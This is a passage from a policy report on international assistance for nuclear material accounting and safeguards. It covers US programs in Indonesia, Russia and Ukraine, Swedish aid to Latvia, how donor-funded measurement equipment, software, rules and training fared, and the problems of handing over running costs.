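NNSA, BAPETEN and the Asia-Pacific Safeguards Network next scheduled a five-day workshop in Jakarta for September 2014 to give practice in domestic safeguards inspections. It was the first workshop INSEP had offered on the subject. By then BAPETEN, which had only received advice ten years earlier, was also helping INSEP explain the additional protocol to other Southeast Asian countries.

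It is harder to say when American support shrank. None of the published accounts gives a date for a handover, a count of visits by year or a total cost. What BAPETEN does today has to be pieced together from its own announcements and from Indonesian training material:

- It deals with the IAEA directly. In June 2025 two inspectors verified the inventories at nuclear sites in Serpong and at the research reactor in Bandung. Between the two visits, the IAEA held its annual review of Indonesia's safeguards work at BAPETEN's office, according to BAPETEN (2025).
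- It kept this up under difficult conditions. BAPETEN's *Safeguards Annual Review Meeting with IAEA Inspectors* describes an earlier review during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the agency said it was ready to receive inspectors.
- It hosts the website of the Asia-Pacific Safeguards Network and has served on the network's steering committee.

Indonesia also produces its own teaching material. One BRIN module, written in Indonesian, teaches staff to apply the additional protocol at their own facilities and to report under the 2006 regulation. An operator's clerk can therefore learn the job without knowing English or attending a course abroad.

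This is decent evidence that routine reporting and inspections no longer depend on American advisers. It does not show whether BAPETEN still uses the laboratory from 2010 or who pays to repair the instruments. The progress also cannot be credited to INSEP alone, because by the end of 2014 Indonesia had sent more people to Japan's main safeguards course than any other country had.

Other partners moved more slowly. Vietnam joined in 2007, and by 2014 it had worked with INSEP on radiation protection, its research reactor, radioactive waste and safeguards, but a safeguards laboratory and national inspections were still only planned for the next two years. Thailand had been a partner since 1997, but in 2014 INSEP was still helping it develop its safeguards rules and prepare to bring its additional protocol into force.

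### What $14.1 million a year can buy

NNSA allotted $14.1 million to INSEP's outreach in fiscal 2022. It also told GAO that the program had engaged more than 100 countries over four years. Dividing one figure by the other gives an average of at most $141,000 per country per year:

$$\frac{\$14.1\text{ million}}{100} = \$141{,}000$$

This average is a poor guide to what any one country received. The spending figure covers one year but the country count covers four, so if only 50 of the countries took part in 2022, the average for those 50 would be $282,000. The spending must also be uneven, because a laboratory costs far more than a place at a workshop. If 25 long-term partners received 80 percent of the money, each would get about $450,000 a year on average, and each of the other 75 countries about $38,000. Part of the total presumably also pays for American salaries and travel.

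The number of countries has grown largely because NNSA's figures cover different things.

| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 25 countries and two regional bodies | INSEP's current partners |
| Undated, about 2018 | More than 40 countries and organizations | INSEP's partners |
| Fiscal 2019 | 85 countries | Every country that NNSA's whole safeguards office engaged that year |
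| About 2020–2024 | More than 100 countries | Every country that INSEP engaged in four years |

If INSEP had spent its 2022 money only on 40 partners, it would have had about $350,000 for each. "Partner" used to mean a country with continuing projects. In 2014 INSEP had more than 100 projects under way and trained over 500 people a year, according to NNSA (2014). An "engaged" country may only have sent someone to a seminar. The safeguards office held 62 events in fiscal 2019, fewer than the 85 countries it engaged, so many of those countries probably just attended a group event.

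A brief engagement can still be valuable. Liberia and Benin joined the NPT in the early 1970s but had never brought a safeguards agreement into force. NNSA's *FY 2019 Impact Report* says that each country brought an agreement and an additional protocol into force after the office held a workshop there that year. Both governments may already have been close to deciding to do so, but the result is easy to verify, and the workshops probably cost much less than a laboratory.

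INSEP has also looked for cheaper ways to stay in touch. *Learning Management System User Requirements* (2021), a study by laboratory and NNSA staff, concluded that existing online training systems would suit most of the program's needs. A more recent INSEP presentation to the Asia-Pacific network included webinars and an online learning system. These should work well for teaching reporting rules, but less well for teaching someone to use a radiation detector.

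Recent budgets do not list INSEP's funding separately. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2025) gives only the total for all international safeguards work, which rose from $76.2 million in fiscal 2024 to $94.2 million in 2025. The administration asked for $83.6 million in 2026, a cut of 11 percent. The reductions it listed for the larger nonproliferation and arms control program included international engagements and training, and it wanted partner countries to pay more of the cost.

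Congress cut the larger program more than the administration had requested, from $227.0 million the year before to $212.0 million for 2026, rather than to $221.0 million. It did so even though it approved more than requested for nonproliferation as a whole. The request for fiscal 2027, also titled *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, is $214.5 million. Its new headings no longer show safeguards separately, so outsiders cannot tell whether spending on advice to foreign authorities is rising or falling.

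The department still plans to help partners build their own controls over nuclear material. It now also presents safeguards as a way to make American reactors easier to export, and it is supporting talks on 20 new nuclear cooperation agreements. Countries that may buy reactors do need stronger authorities, but a country with a few grams of uranium and no reactor plans could find it harder to get an adviser's time.

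### Swedish and Finnish help in the Baltic states

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became independent in 1991 with no nuclear laws or accounting systems of their own, because Moscow had controlled both. Latvia had a research reactor near Riga and more than six kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Lithuania had the large Ignalina nuclear power plant.

Sweden's nuclear inspectorate, SKI, began helping former Soviet republics that year. Unlike the American laboratories, SKI was a national authority in a non-nuclear-weapon state. *Swedish Support Programme on Nuclear Non-Proliferation in Central and Eastern Europe* (Ek, Wredberg and Andersson, 2000) explains that SKI supplied each accounting system as a package that included the design, computers, software, training and at least three years of maintenance. The software followed the Swedish system but was adapted to each site. By June 2000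 it was running at the authorities in Latvia and Lithuania and at Ignalina, while Estonia's program had only just started.

SKI relied on a small group of Swedish consultants, most of whom stayed with the program throughout. Partners often mistook them for SKI staff. Ek and his coauthors all worked for the program or its consultants, so their statement that its results were "very satisfactory" has the same weakness as the American laboratories' accounts.

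Finland's part is less well documented. Finland was one of the early donors, and its experts joined Swedish, Norwegian and Australian colleagues in a group that reviewed draft nuclear laws. The group helped Lithuania prepare its basic nuclear law and advised Latvia on regulations. In July 1994 Finland, Sweden, the United States and the IAEA met Latvian officials in Riga, at Latvia's suggestion, and divided up the work. The IAEA kept a plan of this kind for each recipient state, listing the state's needs and which donor would meet them, and updated it every year. SKI had proposed these plans to prevent duplication.

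Donor coordination only partly worked. *Swedish Nuclear Non-Proliferation Assistance Programme in Russia and Latvia* (Jonter 2004), an outside evaluation published by the Swedish aid agency Sida, which had paid for most of the Swedish program since 1999, found too much duplication among donors overall. In Latvia, Sweden cooperated well with Norway and Germany but less well with the US Department of Energy, and the two sides apparently did not communicate during the project. INSEP's quarterly meetings with the IAEA should reduce this problem, though NNSA cannot learn what Sweden or Japan is planning from those meetings alone.

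Jonter judged the help to Latvia highly successful. By 2004 the country had modern nuclear legislation, an independent regulator and a system that met the requirements of the IAEA and Euratom, the EU's nuclear authority. The evaluation gives two totals for Latvia, 6.0 million and 7.6 million Swedish kronor (roughly €0.7 million and €0.9 million at the June 2000 exchange rate). Even the higher total is modest, at less than €80,000 a year from 1992 to 2003.

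Latvia also had an unusually strong reason to keep the system going, because it wanted to join the EU and had to meet its rules. Sweden ended its bilateral support as Latvia became a member. Indonesia and Vietnam had no comparable deadline or reward, so the Latvian result may be hard to repeat elsewhere.

The system still came close to failing. A Swedish firm had trained one official at the Latvian authority to use the accounting software, and that official died. The successor did not know that Swedish technical support was available, tried to learn the system from the manuals and failed, and the accounting work suffered. Long-term support from a donor is useless if the person doing the accounts does not know about it. Jonter recommended manuals in the local language, a library of key documents and better ways of passing on information. Training a second person would also have helped.

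He also wanted Sweden to replace separate projects with a longer program. That would have required more people, because only two ran the existing program from Stockholm.

### Who has checked the results

Jonter was reasonably independent. He worked at Stockholm University, visited sites in Latvia and Russia, and interviewed officials there and at the IAEA. However, SKI had earlier engaged him to study Sweden's past nuclear weapons research (Jonter 2003, *Making a Historical Survey of a State's Nuclear Ambitions*). He also didn't have time to analyze costs thoroughly. His report still mentions the dead official, the duplication and the poor communication with the Americans, the kind of details a program leaves out of its own brochures.

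No public evaluation of this kind appears to exist for INSEP. GAO described the program in a 2024 report on support for the IAEA but did not test whether partners' accounting had improved. The most favorable statement in GAO's account, that INSEP plays "a vital role" in strengthening safeguards, comes from representatives of the national laboratories, which are paid to deliver the program. The laboratories know the work better than outsiders do, so their view deserves some weight, but they have an interest in the program continuing.

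The same applies to the Indonesian laboratory, since the American account of it comes from the organizations that helped build it. The paper shows that the laboratory opened and that BAPETEN used it five months later. An evaluator visiting Jakarta today could check whether the instruments still work, how many of the trained inspectors remain and how often they have found errors in an operator's figures.

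Ek and his coauthors pointed to another source of evidence, feedback from IAEA inspectors, which SKI used to check how well the systems it had supplied were working. The inspectors regularly compare a country's records with its material, whether or not a donor has helped. NNSA already meets the IAEA every quarter and could ask its partners for permission to publish similar feedback, such as how many reports arrived late before and after the advisers came.

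## Supplying measurement equipment and accounting software: the Russian case

Russia is the largest test of donor-funded nuclear accounting. While the United States helped set up one safeguards laboratory in Indonesia, in Russia it paid for most of the nuclear industry's accounting equipment, supported the writing of national rules and helped build a database to collect the results.

*Nuclear security in Russia* (Bunn and Kovchegin, 2017) cites estimates of 650 to 700 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 170 to 190 tons of separated plutonium in the country, with weapons-usable material in more than 200 buildings. Over two decades, joint US-Russian teams improved security and accounting in some 210 buildings. The US Department of Energy began its laboratory-to-laboratory work in 1994 and, according to GAO, set up the Material Protection, Control and Accounting (MPC&A) program in 1995.

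The Russian case is an imperfect test because Russia was so unlike most countries that need help. It already had thousands of nuclear specialists, some of whom could write their own accounting software. It also had nuclear weapons, which made it secretive about its sites. In 2001 GAO reported that the Department of Energy was improving security for 192 tons of weapons-usable material, while Russian worries about state secrets held up work on several hundred tons more.

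Russia had no comprehensive safeguards agreement, so it never had to satisfy IAEA inspectors that its national accounts were right. A voluntary agreement from 1985 initially covered only one power reactor and one research reactor, where the Soviet Union first tried accounting based on measurements. The Russian case is therefore good evidence about instruments, software and rules, but weaker evidence about how a small authority learns to report to the IAEA.

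### A theft that fitted inside the allowance

Soviet plants tracked responsibility and money more closely than the material itself. A named worker was responsible for each batch and handed it to a colleague after finishing an operation. The accounts mainly recorded the batch's monetary value, and staff checked its mass and isotopic composition only to make sure the product met its specification. Nobody investigated a shortfall within the standard loss allowances.

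Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, took advantage of this, as he explained in a 1996 Frontline television interview (titled *Yuri Smirnov*, which gets his first name wrong). His laboratory handled uranium enriched to about 90 percent and allowed around 3 percent for "irretrievable losses". He worked neatly enough to lose less than that, and between May and September 1992 he carried some of the difference home in small vials. Investigators later found he had taken 1,538 grams. The plant had not noticed the theft. Police found the uranium only because he was standing with neighbors whom they suspected of stealing batteries. Potter and Sokova (2002) describe it as the first theft of its kind in the former Soviet Union that mattered for proliferation.

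An invented example on a similar scale shows why the books looked normal. A laboratory processes 80 kg of highly enriched uranium in two months, so its 3 percent loss allowance is 2.4 kg. It loses 1.4 kg in waste, filters and rinse water, and a worker steals another 0.8 kg. The laboratory ships the remaining 77.8 kg, and nobody investigates because the 2.2 kg shortfall is below the allowance.

With a measured balance, staff have to measure the waste instead of assuming a figure for it. They find 1.4 kg, which leaves 0.8 kg that nobody can explain. Suppose the laboratory measures what comes in and goes out to within 0.1 percent and the waste to within 10 percent. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

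$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.080^2 + 0.078^2 + 0.140^2} \approx 0.18 \text{ kg}$$

Rostechnadzor's *The Basic Rules of Nuclear Material Record and Control* (2012), issued by the Russian nuclear regulator, sets several limits for an unexplained difference, and the smallest one applies. For this laboratory the limits would be three standard errors (0.54 kg), 3 percent of the material it processed and measured (2.4 kg), and 8 kg of uranium-235. The missing 0.8 kg exceeds the smallest limit, so the laboratory must investigate. (The Russian formula subtracts the book figure from the physical one, so missing material appears as a negative number, the reverse of MUF.)

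If the laboratory measured the material entering and leaving only to within 0.5 percent, three standard errors would be about 1.7 kg, and the new method would miss the theft too. Even an accurate balance might come two months after the theft, the normal maximum interval between inventories of the most sensitive material. *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, a case study from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that simpler measures, such as requiring a second person in the room, would probably have helped detect Smirnov's theft or prevented it.

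### Writing the rules

In September 1994 President Boris Yeltsin ordered the government to develop a state accounting system, with federal regulations, an information system and modern equipment. A 1995 law made the operators of nuclear sites responsible for accounting. But the first Basic Rules, which turned that duty into detailed requirements, were not published until 2001 and took effect in January 2002.

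By then American equipment had been arriving for years. The Kurchatov Institute, a research center in Moscow, began working with US laboratories in 1994. Antipov, Ponomarev-Stepnoi and Sukhoruchkin explain in *The Experience of Russia and the United States in Cooperation* that the institute used the US Department of Energy's rules as a basis until the Russian ones took effect. It set up 28 material balance areas, 13 of them in the highest category for material outside weapons and their parts. Later it had to revise its internal rules to match the Russian regulations. A site with fewer specialists might have struggled to do this work twice.

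Russian organizations led the drafting of most national regulations, while the United States provided money and expert comments. Some of these regulations differ considerably from their American equivalents. Rostechnadzor revised the Basic Rules in 2005 and 2012. The 2012 version requires every site to have a designated accounting organization and to correct its books after each physical inventory. Sites must take an inventory at least every two months for the most sensitive material and every year for the least sensitive. A site can lose its license for serious violations.

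The 2012 revision took effect two and a half years after the drafters published a well-developed text for public review. Kovchegin blames the delay mainly on a misunderstanding between the drafters and the Ministry of Justice. The drafters had not understood the ministry's requirements for regulations, and the ministry would not make allowances for the special needs of nuclear security. A donor that funds drafting can do little about such a dispute.

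The rules also have a large gap by design, because material leaves these accounts once it goes into making warheads. It then comes under a separate defense system, about which little is public.

### Making a measurement official

By December 2011 Russian sites had 1,188 items of measurement and bar-coding equipment, including scales, gamma spectrometers and neutron counters. Kovchegin says that the Department of Energy paid for most of them, and that the sites needed another 143. How well the equipment and software fitted Russian rules and practice varied a good deal:

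| Item | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reference materials made in Russia | Good | Certified under Russian rules |
| KIMACS, a Russian accounting program | Good | Certified to handle secret information |
| Imported spectrometers and neutron counters | Partial | Official results also needed certified methods |
| Site software connected to the national database | Mixed | Some systems were incompatible with it |
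| Existing American accounting programs | Poor | Security concerns ruled them out |

Smith, Toth and colleagues explain in *Operational Systems Integration Methodology for Effective and Sustainable MPC&A Systems* that both an imported instrument and the measurement procedure needed certification before a result could legally count in the national accounts. Staff also needed certified reference materials, which are samples of known composition, to calibrate the instrument.

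The work on reference materials went fairly well. Russian institutes made the materials with American support. *Status of Activities to Implement a Sustainable System of MC&A Equipment* (Sanders, Jensen and colleagues, 2010) lists, among others, 2,000 ten-gram units of uranium oxide for 18 sites, and 15 sets of standards for measuring enrichment.

Certified measurement methods took much longer. A method is a written procedure that specialists have tested for a particular measurement, such as finding the mass of uranium-235 in a sample with a neutron counter. Sanders and colleagues list 18 methods that Russian sites needed. In July 2010, 13 were still in development and work on the other five had not begun. A site could itself approve a method for checking figures already in the accounts, but a method for setting those figures needed industry-level approval. Sites could therefore probably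 use some imported instruments to confirm that a container held what its label said, but not to officially determine how much it held.

In 2001 the American program did not pay for formal certification, according to Smith and colleagues. By 2010 it was helping to develop and certify methods. If that support had started earlier, the instruments might have been fully useful sooner.

Work on measuring the losses that the Soviet allowances had covered also came late. Joint work on measuring holdup began only in 2008, and pilot projects on scrap at two processing plants were due to continue through 2012. Scrap is hard to measure because it is often impure and unevenly mixed. But a plant that cannot measure its scrap and holdup has to keep estimating much of what it loses, which is the weakness Smirnov exploited.

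Russia also came to depend on imported equipment. Both the American and Russian teams thought that Russia needed to test domestic replacements and be able to maintain the equipment it had, and by 2010 they were testing a Russian mass spectrometer. The problem persists. *Russian Nuclear Security Update #18* (2024) reports that in 2024 a fuel plant near Moscow sought repairs for two imported mass spectrometers and was willing to accept non-original parts.

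### Software that could handle secrets

The Kurchatov Institute and Los Alamos National Laboratory developed KIMACS, an accounting program that takes readings from scales, spectrometers and neutron counters and can process information at several levels of secrecy. Antipov and colleagues, who worked at the institute, say it was the only program of its kind in Russia to have passed state certification for protecting information. The institute itself paid for the certification, which was expensive. The Russian Navy also uses KIMACS, which suggests the certification was worth the cost.

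With the new instruments and software, the institute completed a physical inventory in 2003 of its most attractive material, the plutonium and the uranium enriched to more than 50 percent.

The underlying commercial software could still cause problems. Hirst (2001) reported in *How Bill put us all at nuclear risk* that in 2000, scientists at the institute ran a Microsoft server package donated by Los Alamos and found that some files for tracking bomb-grade material disappeared from view. Blair (2001), who headed a Washington defense research group, argued that the discovery had exposed a critical flaw in the Department of Energy's own accounting. Microsoft and the US government disputed his interpretation but not the substance of the claim. The institute knew enough to catch the donor's mistake, but a small regulator might have relied on the incomplete records.

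### How a site's report reaches the national record

The national record is a database called the Federal Information System (FIS). Russia began building it in 1996 with help from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Russian specialists studied the equivalent American system. Rosatom is responsible for it. Under the 2012 rules a report travels like this:

1. Staff in a material balance area record every receipt, shipment and other change, along with the measurements behind the figures.
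2. The site uses these records to prepare an inventory list and a report of changes for each balance area.
3. It combines the reports from one or more balance areas into reports for a larger "reporting area".
4. It sends the reporting-area documents to Rosatom and the FIS on an agreed schedule.
5. Rosatom's Situation and Crisis Center, which operates the FIS, processes the data for the federal authorities.

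If a plant moves 5 kg of uranium between two balance areas in the same reporting area, the reporting area's total stays the same. Sites also do not have to routinely send the FIS the material balance, which includes the unexplained difference, though Rostechnadzor can ask for it. If the difference exceeds the limit, the site must tell Rosatom and Rostechnadzor immediately and send a special report within three days. The FIS is therefore mainly a register of what sites say they hold, and the sites are responsible for detecting losses.

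The developers had originally planned to collect much more detail, with every balance area reporting its own inventory and each change to it. But most organizations could not do this in 2002, according to *The Russian Federal Information System for Nuclear Material Control and Accounting* (Berchik, Babcock and colleagues, 2002). About a quarter of the balance areas with the most sensitive material did report in full, all under American contracts.

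Russia had already ordered a simpler reporting method in December 2000, and in January 2002 every civilian organization sent its first summarized inventory. Summarized reporting was a reasonable compromise, since detailed reports from a few sites cannot add up to a national total.

But the early data were crude. Babcock (2006), in *U.S. and Russian Cooperation on the Russian Federal Information System (FIS)*, describes paper reports that each needed a director's signature. Most traveled by courier, and staff in Moscow typed in the figures. Organizations reported their inventories once a year and summarized changes every quarter. The operators reconciled the two annually, but the figures did not have to balance. An organization could report 500 kg one January, net receipts of 20 kg over the year and 510 kg the next January without breaking a reporting rule, even though 10 kg was unaccounted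 for.

The reporting areas were meant to provide more detail without overwhelming the sites. The idea developed at a 2003 workshop with managers of the American system, and Rosatom introduced the areas during changes to the FIS in 2007–2009. Snytnikov and Osokina's *Information Interaction with IAEA on Nuclear Import and Export* reports that the customs service agreed in 2011 to give Rosatom its data on nuclear imports and exports, which staff compare with the sites' reports. This is a useful check because the customs figures come through a different agency, but it cannot reveal a loss inside a plant.

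Different teams had developed the FIS and the sites' own systems as separate projects, and some of the site systems were still incompatible with the FIS. Pitel, Kasumova and colleagues (2006), in *Ensuring the Sustainability of Russian Federation National Nuclear Material Accounting System*, say that neither the funders nor the developers wanted to redesign the systems. Agreeing on a common report format before buying site software would have avoided much of the incompatibility.

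Pitel and colleagues also describe a procedure, developed with American support, for checking that the database matches a site's accounting documents. The first checks had taken place by 2006. They could catch a typing error or a missing report, but could not show that the documents matched the uranium. In 2013 Kovchegin wrote that nobody routinely checked the quality of the detailed data at the sites, and that some sites still reported on paper.

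### The two degree programs

The new systems also needed people to run them. The two governments decided in 1994 to establish a national training center for accounting. By 2013 it offered more than 30 courses and taught several hundred people a year. Large sites set up their own training centers, usually with instructors trained at the national one.

The United States also supported degree programs at the Moscow Engineering Physics Institute and Tomsk Polytechnic University, whose first classes graduated in 1999. Students studied nuclear material accounting and broader nuclear security subjects, and some interned at American facilities. Graduates typically went on to manage accounting systems, while the training centers taught the staff who handled and measured the material.

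Kovchegin graduated from the Moscow program in 2000 and later worked in Moscow for an American consulting firm, supporting the Department of Energy's cooperation with Russia. By 2013, one of his classmates held one of the most senior posts overseeing nuclear accounting at Rostechnadzor. Kovchegin and Mikhaylova (2015), in *Contribution of the U.S. Supported Education Programs to Nuclear Materials Security*, say that graduates worked at a wide range of nuclear sites and institutions. They credit the programs with helping to establish nuclear security as a profession in Russia, where it had not been considered a separate job that needed its own skills.

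Both authors are graduates of the programs. The published figures are hard to reconcile. Kovchegin wrote in 2013 that the programs produced several dozen specialists a year, but the 2015 paper puts the total who had graduated and started careers in the field since the late 1990s at several dozen. Either most graduates did other work or the two papers counted differently. Even a few dozen people could matter a lot in a field this small, particularly if some of them now write or enforce the rules.

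### What was unfinished by 2013

Most accounts of this work come from people who took part in it, including Kovchegin, but he is candid about the gaps. He checked the Russian regulations against seven paragraph 32 measures and found that they only partly covered three: evaluating measurement error, estimating unmeasured material and making sure that staff operate the system correctly.

Statistical analysis was one weak area. Kovchegin says the 2012 rules require it after every inventory but set no specific criteria. This criticism seems too harsh, because the rules do contain numerical limits like those in the laboratory example. The more serious problem was that several sites were still developing methods of analysis. He expected that testing them, training staff and obtaining the equipment would take several years.

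The rules also did not require sites to look for trends across inventories. Suppose the worker in the example takes only 0.2 kg every two months. Each difference is well below the 0.54 kg limit, so no single inventory raises an alarm. After two years and 12 inventories, 2.4 kg has gone. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is:

$$\sqrt{12} \times 0.18 \approx 0.62 \text{ kg}$$

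The loss is now almost four standard errors, so anyone who added up the differences would notice it. DFNC's *Russian Nuclear Security Update* notes that the 2019 revision of the Basic Rules still has no such requirement.

Certified measurement methods were also still in short supply, and Kovchegin thought sites probably needed dozens more. Some methods have to be specific to one plant because its equipment or material is unlike any other plant's.

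Russia also lacked detailed rules for evaluating the accounting system itself. Under the general regulations, the government was to oversee the system and sites were to assess their own performance. The documents explaining how to do this were still being developed, with American support, a year before most of the cooperation ended.

Only a handful of sites had carried out a full initial inventory based on measurements, mostly individual balance areas at research facilities with fairly small amounts of material. The big production sites, which held dozens of tons, had not. Doing so would have taken a lot of time and staff, so the authorities accepted the old Soviet records as the starting point for the new system.

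This weakens everything that relies on those records. If the books list 1,000 kg in a store and the first physical measurement shows 990 kg, the missing 10 kg could be a clerk's mistake from 1975, a loss that fell within the old allowance, or a recent theft. In 2021 the Stimson Center reported that Russia had still not physically measured all its nuclear material, especially old stocks at smaller research facilities.

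## Handing over the running costs when a donor leaves

Accounting equipment needs years of calibration and repairs, and eventually has to be replaced. The United States supplied much of the equipment in Russia before it had a plan for who would pay for this. Balatsky (1999), in *Sustainability Issues. Russian Aspects*, reported many cases of equipment that Russian sites had installed but either never put into operation or did not operate properly.

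In 2002 Congress set a deadline of January 1, 2013 for Russia to take over sole support of the systems that the US Department of Energy had helped install. The department issued interim guidelines for the handover in May 2004, about ten years after the work began, and final ones in December 2006.

### Seven elements and how to score them

The guidelines divide sustainability into seven elements, each with several indicators. The indicators in the table come mainly from a 2004 list printed in *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006), a study by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body. The last two columns show how an American project team might have scored the accounting at an invented research institute.

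| Element | Selected indicator | Evidence at the invented institute | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | Clear roles, and a budget for staff and operations | The budget covers a chief of accounting who does not report to the production manager | High |
| Operating procedures | Written procedures for all key tasks, consistent with regulations | Staff follow a written inventory procedure based on the current Russian rules | High |
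| Staff and training | Training requirements for each post | Test results are on file, but nobody on site can train a new hire | Medium |
| Operational cost analysis | Known lifetime costs, and sources of money other than the United States | Two years of repair bills, but no estimate for replacing the spectrometer | Low |
| Maintenance, repair and calibration | A calibration plan and a supply of critical spare parts | Calibration is up to date, but the American-bought parts are nearly gone | Medium |
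| Performance testing | Staff find and correct faults | No test since the Americans last visited | Low |
| Configuration management | Qualified staff review changes to the system | The team could not see the records of a recent software change | Unknown |

The teams rated each element low, medium, high or unknown. GAO does not say how many indicators a site had to meet to get a high rating, so the ratings probably depended heavily on each team's judgment. Averaging the seven ratings would be a mistake, because a well-written procedure for using a spectrometer will eventually be useless if the institute cannot afford a new one.

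Two of the indicators on the 2004 list were based on the American team's own observations rather than documents. These were that staff followed the procedures and that the equipment was working and well maintained.

The Electrochemical Plant in Zelenogorsk, Siberia, measured its own progress. *The Material Protection, Control and Accounting Sustainability Program Implementation* (Sirotenko, Antonov and colleagues, 2008) describes quarterly analyses that the plant completed and the American team verified. This is good practice for a site that will soon be on its own. However, the plant still relied on a contract with Los Alamos National Laboratory to run this program.

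### Early doubts and an early end

Judging from the breakdown in GAO's 2007 review, the Department of Energy had spent about $1.2 billion on securing and accounting for nuclear material in Russia by the end of fiscal 2006. GAO's later total for the whole two decades, "more than $1 billion", is best read as a minimum. The department also planned to spend $437.8 million on sustaining systems in Russia and other countries from fiscal 2007 to 2013, about $63 million a year.

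GAO doubted that Russia would be ready to take over the running costs. Officials at three of the four civilian research institutes it visited worried about paying for upkeep once American money stopped, and some institutes received no regular government funds for it. Rosatom's deputy head said in September 2006 that Russia no longer needed American help. But Rosatom refused to let GAO into its own sites, so GAO could not compare the four institutes with the large production plants, which may have been better funded.

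The department had finished its upgrades at one site in 1998 without a specific plan for maintaining them, and Russia then kept American officials out from 1999 through 2002. When they returned, they found the equipment in severe disrepair, and the department had to spend about $800,000 to fix it.

Funding for accounting equipment was also at risk, because the American-funded instruments for measuring nuclear material at eight sites still lacked Russian certification, and the Russian government might refuse to maintain uncertified equipment. The department's progress figures also didn't show how much accounting work remained. It counted 175 buildings in Russia and other countries as "secured", but 51 of them still lacked some of their upgrades. Most computerized inventories and bar codes came in the later, "comprehensive" stage, so a building could count as secured before its accounting had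 changed much.

GAO recommended tracking all seven elements at every upgraded site. In May 2007 the department said it was using its indicators at 15 sites and would extend them to the rest, and GAO closed the recommendation. That spring NNSA (2007) also announced a plan with Rosatom for Russia to support the upgrades on its own.

By 2010, according to GAO, NNSA was unlikely to meet the 2013 deadline and was planning to replace equipment that was obsolete, broken or at the end of its expected life. NNSA had spent about $100 million in fiscal 2009 on sustaining systems for Russian warheads and nuclear material. Congress moved the deadline to January 1, 2018.

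In December 2014, three years before the new date, Russia ended most of the cooperation in response to American sanctions over Ukraine. Congress voted that same month to withhold the $92.3 million the department had requested for nuclear material security in Russia, according to Arms Control Today's *White House Reviewing Nuclear Budget* (2015). The gradual handover would therefore have been in trouble even without Russia's decision.

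Security upgrades at eight Rosatom sites were unfinished. A Department of Energy spokesman said Russia would pay for the remaining work, but the Americans could no longer visit to check. A little cooperation continued, including NNSA's technical support to the Russian regulator on 11 regulations.

### What GAO could still establish in 2020

In its 2020 review, GAO compared the last ratings for 25 sites, mostly from 2012 to 2014, with the ones it had reported in 2010. The number of high ratings had risen by about half, and the number of low ratings had fallen by about half.

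That is real progress, but the public version of the review does not give the totals. Seven ratings at each of 25 sites make 175. A 50% increase in high ratings could mean going from 20 to 30, leaving 145 below high, or from 80 to 120, leaving 55.

The sites did best on organization, which also improved the most. It is probably one of the cheapest elements to fix, since a site can assign duties and write plans without buying anything. Funding was harder, and it was among the six most common concerns in the American teams' final reports on the 25 sites. Together, those six made up about 70 percent of all the concerns recorded.

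Two of the six were about physical protection, one about how quickly guards would respond and the other about the state of the protection systems. Most of GAO's examples of unfinished work were also about keeping people out. One site still needed several kilometers of fencing, guard towers and sensors installed. At another, Russia ended cooperation before signing agreements for a $1 million project to move the guards' building and a $300,000 update to the software for alarms and other security systems.

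None of the six concerns was specifically about accounting, but four of them (performance testing, funding, security culture and access to sites) could affect both accounting and protection. Accounting also still had gaps, since the big production sites lacked a full measured inventory in 2013.

At the national level, NNSA reported completing all or most of the work on at least ten of 11 projects. Two of the 11 dealt directly with accounting, one with measurements and the other with the national database, so all or most of the work on at least one of them was done. But NNSA measured progress against its own plans, and a site could still have inaccurate accounting records after a project was finished.

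The six outside experts GAO interviewed thought that Russian sites had probably kept up their defenses against intruders but not against theft by their own staff. One of them feared that sites relying heavily on guards might neglect to modernize their accounting. These opinions are informed but based on few recent visits.

What GAO could not find out is as important as what it could:

- whether the American-funded equipment still works
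- whether sites follow the improved regulations, and whether the regulator punishes those that don't (the people GAO interviewed thought the fines were negligible)
- whether Russian money has replaced American money, on which they disagreed

Russia refused GAO's request to interview its officials, but the donor was also partly to blame for the gaps in GAO's information. NNSA could not produce a full set of documents showing which site projects it had completed, so GAO could not determine even how much of the planned work was done by the time cooperation ended.

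### Ukraine and the missing transition plans

NNSA faced much the same problem in Ukraine, where it received $161.3 million in extra funding after Russia's 2022 invasion. GAO's *Ukraine* (June 2025) examined how the agency intended to hand over its longer-term work, which involved radiation detection and the security of radioactive sources rather than accounting for nuclear material.

NNSA expected Ukraine to take over radiation monitors at border crossings in 2028. It gave no date for two other efforts, protecting radioactive sources and running remote radiation sensors, which Ukraine would take over when the conflict ended or the security situation stabilized.

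The agency's radiological security office used 47 yes-or-no questions about the country and 38 about each site to assess whether partners were ready. One question was whether the site was now paying costs that the office used to cover. This is a stricter test than whether the site has a budget plan, because a site can write a plan without spending anything.

However, the programs had not formally set out what had to happen before a handover, or how those requirements would affect it. NNSA officials cited the uncertain length of the war and Ukraine's uncertain ability to pay. Under martial law, they were also working with different agencies from those that would be responsible in peacetime, so an agency that had learned to run a system might have to pass it on to another.

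GAO recommended formal transition plans that allowed for uncertain timing, and the Department of Energy agreed. In September 2025, NNSA completed plans for both programs. According to GAO, the plans set out timelines and costs for each project, what Ukrainian partners must do to sustain it, and how NNSA will check that they are doing it. GAO has closed this recommendation but still lists a second one as open, which calls for assessing fraud risks when a program's circumstances or services change.

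The new plans contain much of what the Russian program lacked in its early years, although nobody has yet shown that Ukraine can carry them out. Efforts that NNSA had already handed over may also bring new costs. For example, when NNSA transferred the management of radiation sensor data, it gave Ukraine 30 user licenses that somebody will have to renew after three years.

### Leaving on a date or on a condition

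If the donor sets a fixed date for ending aid, the host's finance ministry knows which year to start budgeting for the running costs. But the date can arrive before the sites are ready, as the 2013 deadline would have. Tying the end of aid to a condition protects a host that needs more time, but nobody knows which year to plan for, and the host has less reason to hurry if meeting the condition means losing the aid.

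A donor could set a date for leaving and also require a site to reach a high rating on cost analysis and on maintenance a year earlier. If the site fell short, the donor would extend only the help the site needed for those two elements. Donors should also agree on when to leave. In 2007 the US Defense Department planned to stop sustaining Russian warhead sites in 2011, while the Department of Energy planned to continue until 2013, so one Russian ministry faced two deadlines.

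### Sharing the cost from the start

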